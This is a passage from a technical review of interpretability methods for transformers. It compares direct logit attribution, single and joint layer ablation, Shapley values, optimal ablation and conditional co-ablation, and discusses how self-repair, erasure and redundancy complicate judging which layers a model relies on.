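Here the later layers may have compensated, or the score may be misleading as an explanation. Recalculating the later layers' direct effects after the ablation, as the Chinchilla study did, shows how they compensated. A contribution that rises from about zero suggests that a later layer has taken over, while a negative contribution that moves towards zero suggests that erasure has stopped. Opposite contributions from two layers in the intact model don't establish erasure, because an earlier layer could be causing both. Researchers can test for erasure by hiding the output of the first of the two layers from the suspected eraser and checking whether the opposing contribution disappears.

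Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, ran this test on a small four-layer transformer. Six of the eight attention heads in its third layer together removed all but 12% of what one head in the first layer had written to the stream. When Janiak and colleagues hid the first-layer head's output from these six heads, 91% of it remained, so the later heads were responding to the early one.

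They also found that the early head's scores could be misleading. They looked for tokens whose output weights align with what the head writes, and built prompts on which the model predicts those tokens. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the head a substantial score for favouring "bottom" over "top". They then fed the head 300 different samples of unrelated text, and its score hardly changed, whereas the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed drastically under the same test.

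The head does add to the logit of "bottom", and the score measures this correctly, so Janiak and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that the head does not directly contribute to these predictions. But their experiment shows that the head adds about the same amount whether or not the text is about a cupboard, so it can't explain why the model predicted "bottom" here. They picked these prompts to expose the problem and tested one head of one small model, so the result is little evidence of how common such scores are. The test takes little compute and works on any layer. It involves changing the layer's input and checking whether its score changes. If the score does depend on the prompt and the loss is still small, compensation is the more likely cause.

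### Opposite signs

A layer can lower the answer's logit directly and still raise it overall. Suppose a layer has a score of −2, but later layers use its output to add 5 to the logit. Zeroing the layer has a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −5, so the removal loss is 3. Rushing and Nanda found the reverse on some tokens, where removing a head with a positive direct effect raised the correct logit because later parts overcompensated.

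Measuring the direct and indirect effects separately reveals either case, but it does not show whether the indirect effect existed in the intact model or appeared only because the ablation was so drastic. Scaling the layer's output down by 10%, then by half, then to zero helps to distinguish these possibilities. If the signs already disagree after the 10% reduction, the later layers were probably using or opposing the layer's output all along. If they disagree only when the output is near zero, a more likely cause is that the later layers are receiving unfamiliar inputs.

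A negative score also does not show that a layer's role is to suppress the answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined tokens that lost out to another prediction and added up all the negative contributions to them. The ratio of negative to positive contributions was within 0.02 of the ratio for a competing token in every model tested, and the ratio for a random token was 1. Removing the eight most negative parts raised the losing token by about as much as the same operation raised its competitor, so the effect of these parts was evidently not specific to the losing token. Before calling a layer a suppressor, researchers should calculate its score for several other tokens on the same prompt. If those scores are just as negative, the layer is not suppressing this answer specifically.

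### Can this view excuse any failed explanation?

The obvious objection to this view is that a supporter can attribute every mismatch to compensation or indirect effects, so no removal experiment could ever count against an explanation. For example, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared ways of selecting the parts that matter in transformers that find formulas to fit data. Direct logit attribution consistently selected more parts than methods based on replacing activations, and the paper concludes that it is less suitable for this purpose because it includes many unnecessary parts. A supporter could reply that the extra parts do have direct effects and that other parts compensate when they are removed. That may be true, but it is unsupported unless the compensation is measured.

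The best reply to the objection is that researchers must state in advance which effect a method estimates, and then test the method against that effect. Chen and colleagues did this when they compared parts within a layer. Their scores estimate how strongly a part influences later attention or later feed-forward parts. To test the attention scores, they subtracted the part's output from the inputs of later attention parts only. For the feed-forward scores, they subtracted it from the inputs of later feed-forward parts only. Removing the part entirely would have mixed both influences with its direct effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) is similarly explicit. It uses direct scores to rank attention heads but does not assume that they add up to the effect of an intervention, and it measures ablation separately.

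Methods can fail under this rule, as attribution patching did on some of the models discussed earlier. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a similar failure for connections between parts, with scores that explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* offers a partial remedy by flagging unreliable scores so that researchers can use second derivatives to correct only those. On Gemma-2-2B, the diagnostic flagged 19% of components, and correcting them reduced the median error by 30%. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 7%, and the error fell by only 10%.

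For direct logit attribution, though, the rule is easy to satisfy. The derivation guarantees that the scores match the drop in the logit when everything else is frozen, so testing this match can reveal a programming error but not a bad explanation. The objection therefore still partly holds. The score establishes that layer 9 added 3 to the logit, but the claim that the model gave its answer because of layer 9 also requires evidence that the contribution depended on the prompt and that later layers did not cancel it.

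### What has changed since 2023

Later work supports the distinction between direct and total effects but makes large direct scores harder to interpret. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single attention heads in several model families and on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Researchers therefore cannot correct removal losses by assuming that 70% of the damage is always repaired.

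Erasure also appears to be routine in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, trace most of this cancellation to general damping by feed-forward parts that is not specific to the previous layer's output. In such models, a layer's direct score will often overstate how much of its contribution survives to the output.

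In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further and argue that apparent self-repair is opposition that was present before the ablation. They tested this mainly on one true-or-false task. If it holds more widely, the erasure network is a better model of compensation than the self-repair network, and the goalkeeper comparison gives too much credit to layers with large shares and small losses.

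## The view that layers must be tested together

If a network can get the right answer from either of two layers, removing one of them causes no loss, but removing both makes the network fail completely. Supporters of this view conclude that single removals are the wrong standard for any attribution, whichever effect it measures, and that researchers have to remove layers in combination.

### When either layer is enough

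We can illustrate this with a three-layer network. Layers 1 and 2 each add 1 to a number s in the stream, and the network's last step adds 10 × min(s, 1) to the answer's logit. Layer 3 adds 1 to the logit directly. With all three layers, s is 2 and the logit is 10 + 1 = 11. Without layer 1, s is 1 and the logit is still 11. Without layers 1 and 2, s is 0 and the logit is 1.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
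|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conductance, zero baseline | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The gradient is zero for the first two layers because s is already above the cap. Conductance tracks s as it rises from zero and assigns each layer half of the rise to 1, assuming that both outputs grow in proportion to the input. For the Shapley value, restoring the first of layers 1 and 2, in either order, adds 10 and restoring the other adds nothing, so each averages 5.

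In this example, gradient times activation has a perfect rank correlation with the removal losses, although both assign all the credit to a layer that supplies 1 of the 11 units. The Shapley values have a rank correlation of −1 with the losses. Anyone who tests explanations by removing one layer at a time would therefore accept gradient times activation and reject the Shapley values, which are the better explanation.

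If layer 2 is changed so that it adds 1 only when layer 1 is missing, every combination of layers still produces the same logit, so the Shapley values are still 5, 5 and 1. But layer 2 now contributes nothing in the intact network. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *GIM* that these two cases should be treated differently. If two soldiers fire fatal shots at a prisoner at the same moment, both are responsible, even though either shot would have been enough. But if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived Sarajevo, we still wouldn't say that cancer killed him. By this argument, a redundant layer deserves credit only if it was active. Neither Shapley values nor joint removal can distinguish the two cases, so we have to look at what layer 2 adds during a normal run.

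### Measuring interactions

The interaction between two layers is the loss from removing both, minus the two separate losses:

I(1, 2) = loss(1, 2) − loss(1) − loss(2).

In the example, the interaction is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10. The interaction is positive when each layer matters more once the other is removed, as with redundant layers, and negative when each matters less, which often happens when one layer works on the other's output. In the doubling network, removing either layer lowers the output by 2 and removing both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

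Testing pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three layers can supply the 10 units, removing one or two of them causes no loss, and removing all three causes a loss of 10. All the pairwise interactions are zero, and the whole effect is a three-way interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, the loss from removing a group is the sum of its members' separate losses plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A group of ten has 1,013 such terms.

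Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John by replacing the outputs of attention heads with outputs from sentences about three unrelated people. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the ones that do this task. Replacing those 26 lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75 on average, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The gap comes from the other 118 heads. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 are intact but raises it by 1.08 when the 26 are also replaced, so one score per head cannot record both effects.

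One of the same model's "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, comes close to the either-layer example. Replacing this head's output in the intact model lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which put it twelfth among the heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead ran the model on the sentence about unrelated people and restored only this head's original output, the difference rose by 2.575, more than for any other head. Restoring heads one at a time can also miss heads that matter. Nine heads that help the model detect a repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one ranked that high by restoration, because their effect depends on what other heads are doing.

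Two parts of a network can interact without one compensating for the other. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports appreciable interactions between an attention head and a feed-forward part in three cases, all in a model with 1.5 billion weights. In two of these cases, the feed-forward part came before the head, so it could not have responded to the head's removal.

### Redundant parts in small transformers

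Ye's *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* most directly tests whether redundancy causes mismatches between gradient scores and removal losses. The networks have four layers, each with four attention heads and one feed-forward part, and Ye scored these 20 parts separately rather than whole layers. The networks learned to sort or reverse lists of three to seven numbers, and Ye then tested them on lists of eight to eleven.

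A part's score was the size of the gradient of the network's error with respect to the part's weights, adjusted for how many weights it has. This measures how much the error would respond to small changes in those weights. Engineers use such scores to decide what to prune. The scores don't divide up an output the way conductance or relevance propagation does, so their failure doesn't necessarily mean that those methods fail too.

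The average rank correlations with removal losses, 0.72 for reversing lists and 0.27 for sorting them, come from mean ablation. Zero ablation gave 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement does not explain the difference between the two tasks. The sorting networks differed only in their random starting point, but their correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

Ye calls a part a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by removal, and a "hidden hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. Among the attention heads of the ten sorting networks, 21 of the 35 bloats were in the second layer and 17 of the 31 heroes were in the last. Redundancy may not explain all of this pattern. The average gradient was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last, so the score is biased towards earlier layers regardless of what their heads do.

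The evidence for redundancy is the average loss of 43.8 points from removing the bloats together, compared with 3.1 for one at a time. These averages hide large differences between networks. These are four of the ten:

| Sorting network | Intact accuracy | Average loss, one at a time | Loss, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 4040 | 73% | −0.5 | 73 |
| Seed 6060 | 72% | 2.7 | 72 |
| Seed 3030 | 72% | −1.3 | 10 |
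| Seed 42 | 78% | 9.0 | 14 |

Removing single layers from the first network made no difference, but removing them together left it unable to sort any list correctly. In the last network, the loss from removing layers together was less than twice the average loss from removing one, so there is no sign of redundancy. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place, which can make moderate damage look like total failure.

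Another of Ye's results is more direct evidence against using single removals as the standard. In the sorting networks, removing together the two parts that the gradient score most overrated relative to single removals caused a loss of 25.4 points, while removing the two it most underrated caused a loss of 13.9. The gradient ranking therefore matched the effect of removing pairs better than the single-removal ranking did. In the reversing networks the result was the opposite, with losses of 10.1 and 36.4 points. Results varied widely between networks in both tasks, but the sorting result shows that when a gradient score and a single-removal loss disagree, the removal loss can be the misleading one.

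### Finding a dormant backup

Joint removal is most useful when researchers know which parts to remove together, and a dormant backup gives little sign of itself. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that scores from the intact model cannot always find one. Their proof uses a model with a primary part, a backup and an irrelevant part, in which the logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w.

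Here q is 1 if the primary part is present and 0 if it is removed, b is the backup's activation (1 in the intact model and 0 when the backup is removed), and w is the change in the logits that produces the right answer. The irrelevant part also has an activation of 1 but is not in the formula.

When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 for any b. Removing the backup therefore has no effect and its gradient is zero, as with the irrelevant part. Any score that uses only a part's activation, gradient and single-removal effect must be the same for both. After we remove the primary part, the bracket equals b. Removing the backup now deletes w, while removing the irrelevant part still has no effect.

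The proof does not cover every kind of evidence. Gong and colleagues could identify GPT-2's known backup heads well without removing anything, by looking at where each attention head attends. But they already knew that these heads attend to the name to be copied. Without such knowledge, a researcher wouldn't know what pattern to look for.

Their own method, conditional co-ablation, starts by removing a known group of parts, S. It then compares the effect of removing each other part u with and without S in place:

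growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present.

The method measures size over the model's whole output distribution, so it doesn't require the right answer. Growth is large for a dormant backup and zero for an irrelevant part. It is also zero for a part that matters equally in both conditions, because the subtraction cancels the part's ordinary importance.

A second proof connects the method to interactions. Before we take sizes, the change in u's effect is exactly the sum of all the interactions that link u to members of S:

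effect(u, S removed) − effect(u, S present) = Σ over non-empty R ⊆ S of I(R ∪ {u}).

If S contains layers 1 and 2 and u is layer 3, this sum is I(1, 3) + I(2, 3) + I(1, 2, 3). For the network in which any one of three layers is enough, the sum is 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. The method therefore detects a three-way interaction that no test of pairs would reveal. But it measures only the total, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

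Gong and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small, with the three main name movers as S. These heads directly contribute about 2.5 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads for these three. The table shows how well different rankings separated those eight from the other 133 heads. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

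| What the ranking measures | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of single removal, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal once the main heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the right name | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. The last ranking did best, but it requires knowing the right and wrong names, and it closely resembles the method the earlier researchers used to choose the eight backups. The ranking by growth scored 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads were documented backups.

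The method looks weaker in other cases. For twelve other combinations of heads and prompts, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads, then estimated how much each remaining head contributed to the repair by fixing its output at the value it had in the intact network. Growth correlated positively with this estimate in eleven of the twelve, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Which heads count as backups also depends on how researchers remove the main ones. Gong and colleagues set the main heads' outputs to zero. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead replaced them with outputs from another sentence, three of the eight documented backups had almost the same effect whether or not the main name movers were in place. The effect of another of the eight rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

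### What the alternatives cost

Several methods deal with interactions between layers, but they need very different amounts of computation. The figures below are the number of damaged or partly restored runs needed per input for a model with 32 layers.

| Method | Runs per input | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each layer alone | 32 | Any redundancy |
| Remove each layer alone, then restore each alone | 64 | Which layers interact with which |
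| Remove every pair | 496 | Redundancy among three or more layers |
| Remove every group of four | 35,960 | Redundancy among five or more |
| Conditional removal, after removing a chosen three | 59 | Backups for layers outside the chosen three |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 3,100 | Why a layer has the value it has |
| Remove every subset | 4.3 billion | Nothing, for the chosen replacement |

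Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute. In the either-layer example, restoring layer 1 adds 10 if it comes back before layer 2 and 0 if it comes back after, so averaging over 100 random orders estimates its Shapley value of 5 with a standard error of 0.5. But a layer that adds 5 regardless of which other layers are present has the same Shapley value, so we also need the interactions to tell whether the 5 comes from redundancy.

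Conditional removal takes little compute because the researcher chooses which group to remove first. Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B with 48 prompts in six minutes on a single GPU. If nobody knows which parts might have backups, the researcher has to guess or repeat the scan for many groups.

Altering the gradient to account for interactions, as the GIM method does, takes even less compute. Edin and colleagues designed GIM for a form of redundancy inside attention. An attention head spreads weights that sum to 1 over the tokens in a text. Suppose it puts half its weight on each of two tokens that carry the same information, with a value of 1, and almost none on a third token with a value of 0. If we block one of the first two tokens, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. If we block both, the weight moves to the third token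 and the output drops to 0.

The ordinary gradient fails here for a reason we can write down. If token j has attention score aⱼ and weight sⱼ, and gⱼ is how much the output z rises per unit of weight on that token, then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · (gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ).

The sum is the weighted average of g over all the tokens. In the example, both important tokens have g = 1 and the average is almost exactly 1, so the gradient for each is close to zero.

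GIM runs the model normally but recalculates the softmax with more even weights when it computes the gradients. If the three attention scores are 4, 4 and 0, the third token's weight rises from 0.9% to 6.3% under the setting Edin and colleagues used. The average then falls further below 1, and the terms no longer come close to cancelling. GIM also holds the normalising factor fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities.

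Edin and colleagues ran a joint test of GIM on seven language models, removing growing sets of top-ranked or bottom-ranked items. In a small Llama model, GIM ranked internal representations clearly better than integrated gradients did in the early layers and slightly worse in the middle and late ones. The softmax change improved explanations of the input for most models but sometimes made them worse for one of the Qwen models. Edin and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the gains come from handling redundancy. For whole layers, GIM solves only part of the problem, because its softmax change deals with tokens competing within one attention head. In the example with the capped signal, GIM would still give layers 1 and 2 a score of zero.

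### Every subset of a twelve-layer model

If a model is small enough, we can test every subset of its layers instead of sampling. Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2026), in *TACTICL*, tested all 4,096 subsets of the layers of TabPFNv2, a 12-layer transformer that predicts a missing column of a table from example rows. They did this for 47 datasets, 34 with categories to predict and 13 with numbers, and calculated exact Shapley values from the results. They wanted to find out which layers they could drop to make the model faster.

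On average, the first layer was by far the most important to keep, but the values varied so much between datasets that no single ranking of the layers held for all of them. An average over datasets would therefore be a poor standard for judging an attribution, which explains predictions on one dataset at a time. The first layer also wrongly appeared safe to remove under several scores that take less compute, including one based on how little a layer changes the stream.

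For half of the datasets, at least one set of three layers could be removed without any loss. This slightly overstates the redundancy, because there are 220 ways to choose three layers, and the best result on a given test set will be partly due to luck.

Koshil and colleagues also replaced layers with small networks trained to imitate them. With these substitutes, the first three layers became safe to replace in the classification tasks, and the last layer became the one to keep. The first layer evidently does something essential but simple enough for a small network to copy. Even exact Shapley values therefore depend on what replaces a removed layer.

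Complete data also make it possible to check shortcuts. Koshil and colleagues tried a greedy search, which removes the layer whose loss does the least harm, measures the damaged model again, and repeats. It stayed close to the best possible choice until about six layers had been removed, then fell well behind. They take its early success as support for the assumption that a decision about one layer does not depend on decisions about the others. That conclusion is too strong, because the search takes new measurements after every removal. In the either-layer example, it would remove layer 1 without harm, then keep layer 2 because the new measurements would show that it had become essential. The search would succeed even though each layer can be removed safely only if the other stays.

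### How large a unit to remove

Redundancy causes no trouble when all the redundant parts belong to the same unit. If we treat layers 1 and 2 of the example as one block, removing it causes a drop of 10, which is also the block's Shapley value. Removing larger units is therefore a simple way to test parts together, provided redundant parts are in the same unit.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found an effect that was easy to see across a group of layers but nearly invisible in single heads. They studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses among options, each with a short name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions to see whether the model would follow the name or the description. On 320 questions, one version of the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time. When they blocked the names from directly affecting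 the option scores in layers 14 to 17, the figure fell to 16.2%.

No single attention head accounted for more than 8.8 points of this effect. On two held-out kinds of question, removing the twenty most influential heads lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 65.0%, while blocking the four layers lowered it to 19.4%. The effect was less evenly spread over layers than over heads. On the full set of questions, blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points, about four-fifths of the drop from blocking all four layers.

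Khan and colleagues also give a good example of a real model with two routes that are each sufficient. With the names in their proper places, accuracy was 90.3%. It was 90.6% when they blocked the route from the names in every layer and 88.4% when they blocked the route from the descriptions. Because either route is enough, removing one at a time makes it seem that neither matters much. Moving the names revealed the dependence without removing anything, because the two routes then led to different answers. Such inputs are a useful alternative to joint removal when researchers can build them.

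Units can also be groups of heads spread over many layers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of GPT-2 small to find groups of heads that are well placed to pass information to one another. One group of 30 included all five heads known to copy repeated text. Fixing the outputs of those five at their averages destroyed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy a repeated block of random tokens, and fixing all 30 destroyed 94.7%. Wang attributes the difference to redundant mechanisms in the other 25 heads, which have little effect individually. That is plausible, but the 25 could instead be supplying information that the five need, or making small contributions that add up. Fixing only the 25 would help to decide between these explanations.

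At the other extreme, a unit can be too small to measure at all. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed individual neurons and groups of neurons from the feed-forward parts of a model with 1.5 billion weights, and measured how much worse it became at predicting its own written reasoning. Mishra did this separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings:

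| Neurons removed at once | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The ranking of single neurons is essentially noise. A typical neuron's effect was about a quarter of the smallest change that Mishra could distinguish from rounding error. Rankings became reproducible for groups of about 100 neurons, and the correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups.

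Mishra also compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects, for 50 groups of 100 neurons. The two had opposite signs in 90% of the groups. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel. This is weaker evidence of interaction than it looks, because each sum combines 100 measurements, most of them below the noise level, and a slight bias in them could produce the same pattern. The result is still a good reason not to judge a group by adding up scores for single neurons.

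A layer of this model has 8,960 neurons, far more than a group of 100, so the losses from removing whole layers should be easier to reproduce. Researchers can easily check this by ranking the layers by removal loss on each half of the inputs and comparing the two rankings. If the rankings agree at only 0.5, an attribution can't be expected to agree with the removal losses at 0.9.

A reproducible score can still be wrong. Mishra also scored attention heads by their effect on the model's final answer, given the reasoning it had already written. Since the reasoning normally states the answer, removing a head had hardly any effect. The same head ranked first on all five data samples, with 97% of the total importance, but the order of the rest was close to arbitrary. Pruning heads by this ranking left accuracy 27.6 points lower than pruning by a ranking based on the reasoning itself.

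### Does removing more parts prove less?

Critics of joint tests can also object that removing several layers gives the rest of the model inputs even less like those it received in training, so a large joint loss may show only that the model has broken down. By this argument, the 43.8 points that Ye's sorting networks lost are weak evidence of what the removed parts had been doing.

The best reply is to remove other groups that should do similar damage and see whether they have the same effect. Wang compared the group of 30 heads with random groups that had the same number of heads in each layer. Removing the 30 heads destroyed 94.7% of the copying ability, while removing the random groups destroyed a median of 1.9%, so the number of heads removed can't explain the loss.

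Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main name movers in depth, damage to task performance and how far their removal shifted the model's output. When they removed each of these sets first, in place of the name movers, the average score for recovering the known backups fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, which is below chance. Recovery therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much their removal disrupted the model. Ye's results include no comparison with random groups of the same size, so the critics' objection is stronger there.

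Even with matched controls, unrelated layers can appear to interact because accuracy has a floor at the level of guessing. Suppose a model scores 60% on questions with four options, and removing either of two layers reduces its score to 25%. Removing both still leaves it at 25%, so the interaction is 35 − 35 − 35 = −35 points, even if the layers have entirely different functions. Measuring the loss in logits avoids this floor, but removing the layers may still leave the model badly broken.

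This problem especially affects Shapley values because they give equal weight to every stage of restoring the layers. In a 12-layer model, half the weight in a layer's value goes to gains measured while at least six of the other eleven layers are missing. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem in their study of cornerstone layers by removing at most four neighbouring layers at a time. This keeps the remaining model closer to the one under study, but layers at opposite ends of the network are never removed together. If two such layers can each compensate for the other's absence, both could still look unimportant.

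## Does removing a layer show what the intact model relied on?

Removing layers in groups can expose redundancy, but the loss still comes from a damaged model, whereas an attribution describes what each layer did in the intact model. The three views differ first on how much we can infer about the intact model from the damaged one.

The loss from replacing a layer's output combines three quantities:

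removal loss = what the layer supplied + harm from the replacement − compensation by later layers.

The loss from replacing a layer's output equals what the layer supplied, plus any harm the replacement itself does, minus the damage that later layers offset, which is called compensation. The layer supplies both its direct contribution to the answer and anything later layers take from it. The replacement does harm if later layers have never received such a value, or if it points them to a wrong answer. A loss of 4 logits could mean that the layer supplied 4 and nothing else happened, or that it supplied 9, the replacement removed another 1 and later layers restored 6.

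Supporters of the matching view need the harm to be small and need a reason to subtract compensation from the layer's credit. Defenders of direct attributions think the experiment creates both the harm and the compensation. Researchers who test layers jointly worry mainly about compensation, because it can make an important layer look unimportant.

### The least harmful replacement

In 2024 Li and Janson proposed a way to limit the harm from replacements. They point out that a replacement deletes information about the input and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed model may treat the input as a different one, or it may receive a combination of values that no training example produced and become incoherent.

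Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the layer's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a), where g(a) = average over x of L( M(x, a), M(x) ).

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, a) is the output when we fix the layer's output at a and recompute the later layers, and L measures how far apart the two are.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than a*. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so neither loss can be below g(a*). Resample ablation draws its replacements at random, so its loss is an average of g over the draws, and an average cannot be below the smallest value. If three possible replacements have g = 2, 5 and 8, resampling uniformly among them gives an average loss of 5, while always using the first gives a loss of 2.

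A constant contains no information about the particular input, so optimal ablation deletes as much information as the other three methods. Any extra loss under those methods must come from the values they insert. The increase in loss under optimal ablation is an upper limit on how much the missing information raised the ablated model's loss, because even the best constant may add a little loss of its own.

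Li and Janson compared the methods by ablating one attention head or feed-forward part of GPT-2 small at a time, using the sentences about Mary and John. The table gives the result for the median part.

| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Excess due to the inserted value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Output on another input | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Mean output | 33.0% | 67.0% |

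By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the typical loss under zero ablation came from inserting the zero. The more targeted replacement, which changes only the names in the sentence, did much better, since the optimal loss was 88.9% of the loss it produced. Its ranking of the parts also had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, the highest of any method compared.

These figures cast doubt on judging attributions by zeroing layers, but they cover one task in one small model, and no whole layers. They also depend on what we count as harm. In the earlier example, layer 5 adds 100 for every question and the last step subtracts it. Optimal ablation would set the layer's output to 100 and cause no loss, so the entire 50-point drop from zeroing would count as spoofing, even though the network needs the 100. Optimal ablation tests whether a model uses a layer to tell inputs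 apart, which is a narrower question than whether it relies on the layer at all.

The method also does not remove compensation. The search for a* measures the loss after later layers have responded, so it may select a constant that those layers compensate for especially well. A low optimal loss shows that the model can perform well without the layer's information, but the intact model may still have relied on the layer.

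Later studies have used optimal ablation without making it the standard. Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, include it as one way of finding the parts that perform a task. The search starts from the part's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) replaces the search with a formula when the aim is to prune single units. If a unit has activation A_s on input s, and we approximate the change in loss by g_s(c − A_s) + ½h_s(c − A_s)², setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

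c* = Σ h_s A_s / Σ h_s − Σ g_s / Σ h_s.

The first term is an average of the activations that gives more weight to inputs on which the loss curves sharply. The second term corrects for the slope of the loss at the original activations. If the curvature h_s is the same for every input and the slopes g_s cancel, c* is the ordinary mean, so mean ablation is optimal to this approximation. Mean ablation does worse when a few inputs are much more sensitive than the rest.

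*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, although it describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model. It repeats those experiments with mean ablation and mentions optimal ablation only as an alternative.

### Several causes of self-repair

Later layers still respond to the removal even when the replacement is harmless. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found this response far less regular than in the Chinchilla study. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect on a token hardly predicted how much the logit changed when they ablated the head.

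One cause is the final normalisation, which scales up what remains of the stream after an ablation. If the scale it divides by changes from S to S′, and we measure the direct effect at the original scale, the change in the correct logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect.

In the earlier example, the ablated head had contributed 0.5 to a logit of 10. Scaling up the remaining 9.5 by 5.3% instead of 2% would cancel the loss. With any larger increase, removing the head would raise the logit, even though the head had supported it.

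Rushing and Nanda saw normalisation respond to a missing head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Nothing else can respond there, because the layer's attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel. For one head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The normalisation scale shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output by resampling, on 99% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it.

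Across many layers of several models, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda offer this figure as a rough indication. They cut off every token's percentage at 0 and 100 before averaging, which probably raised the average, because noisy values around 30% fall below 0 more often than above 100. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different ratio. An experimenter can remove normalisation's contribution by holding S at its value in the intact model.

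Small groups of neurons caused more of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final feed-forward part offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens examined. But there was no dedicated repair neuron. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten most helpful neurons for each token on which repair was largest, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. Many of the helpful neurons lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, so their repair came from reduced erasure rather than a new contribution.

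They also suggest a reason why true backups might exist. If each layer acts to reduce the error in the model's current guess, several heads may be able to do the same job, and a later one will do it when an earlier one hasn't. As evidence, they fed GPT-2's backup name movers the stream that the main name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy the name. But heads that continue repeated text did not seem to be repaired, so this explanation can't apply to every head.

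Noisy repair removes a fraction of a component's measured effect, but components vary so widely in importance that this will seldom make an important one look unimportant. It is more likely to change the ranking of layers with similar losses.

### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later parts of the model constantly counteract an earlier signal, and they stop doing so when an experimenter removes that signal.

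A single deletion can't test this, because it gives only two observations, before and after. A part that changes gradually and one that switches on halfway can give the same two observations. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They gave Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B pairs of statements, one true and one false, differing only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each statement was true. In each model they identified one or two neurons as central to this judgment. Giving these neurons the values they take on the opposite statement reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 53–57%.

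For each statement, let m be the average of a core neuron's values on the two members of the pair, and Δ the partner's value minus the statement's own. The experiment sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ.

At a dose λ of 1 the neuron keeps its own value, at 0 it sits halfway and carries no verdict, and at −1 it takes the partner's value. At each dose, they measured what a later neuron or other single direction r contributed to the verdict, meaning how far the lead fell when they gave r the value it would have on the partner statement. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

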